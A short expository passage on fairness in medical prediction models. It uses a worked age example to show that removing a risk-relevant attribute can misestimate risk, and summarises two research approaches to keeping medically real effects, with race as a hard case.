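Removing an attribute from a model can also harm patients if that attribute affects their risk. Suppose a disease affects 2% of younger patients and 10% of older ones, and the two groups are the same size. If a model could not use age, directly or indirectly, it would estimate a 6% risk for otherwise identical patients. That is three times the true risk for the younger patients and too low for the older ones, who might not get treatment they need.

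Yang and colleagues argue that a model's reliance on an attribute should match the attribute's real effect on the disease, such as the effect of sex on breast cancer. Kavak and colleagues allow for such effects by letting developers exempt medically useful variables from the penalty. Both approaches require someone to know which effects are real. Race is especially difficult because it may predict illness through poverty or access to care, and that link can change from one place or decade to another. Yang and colleagues let the people who deploy the model decide whether to use such a link.
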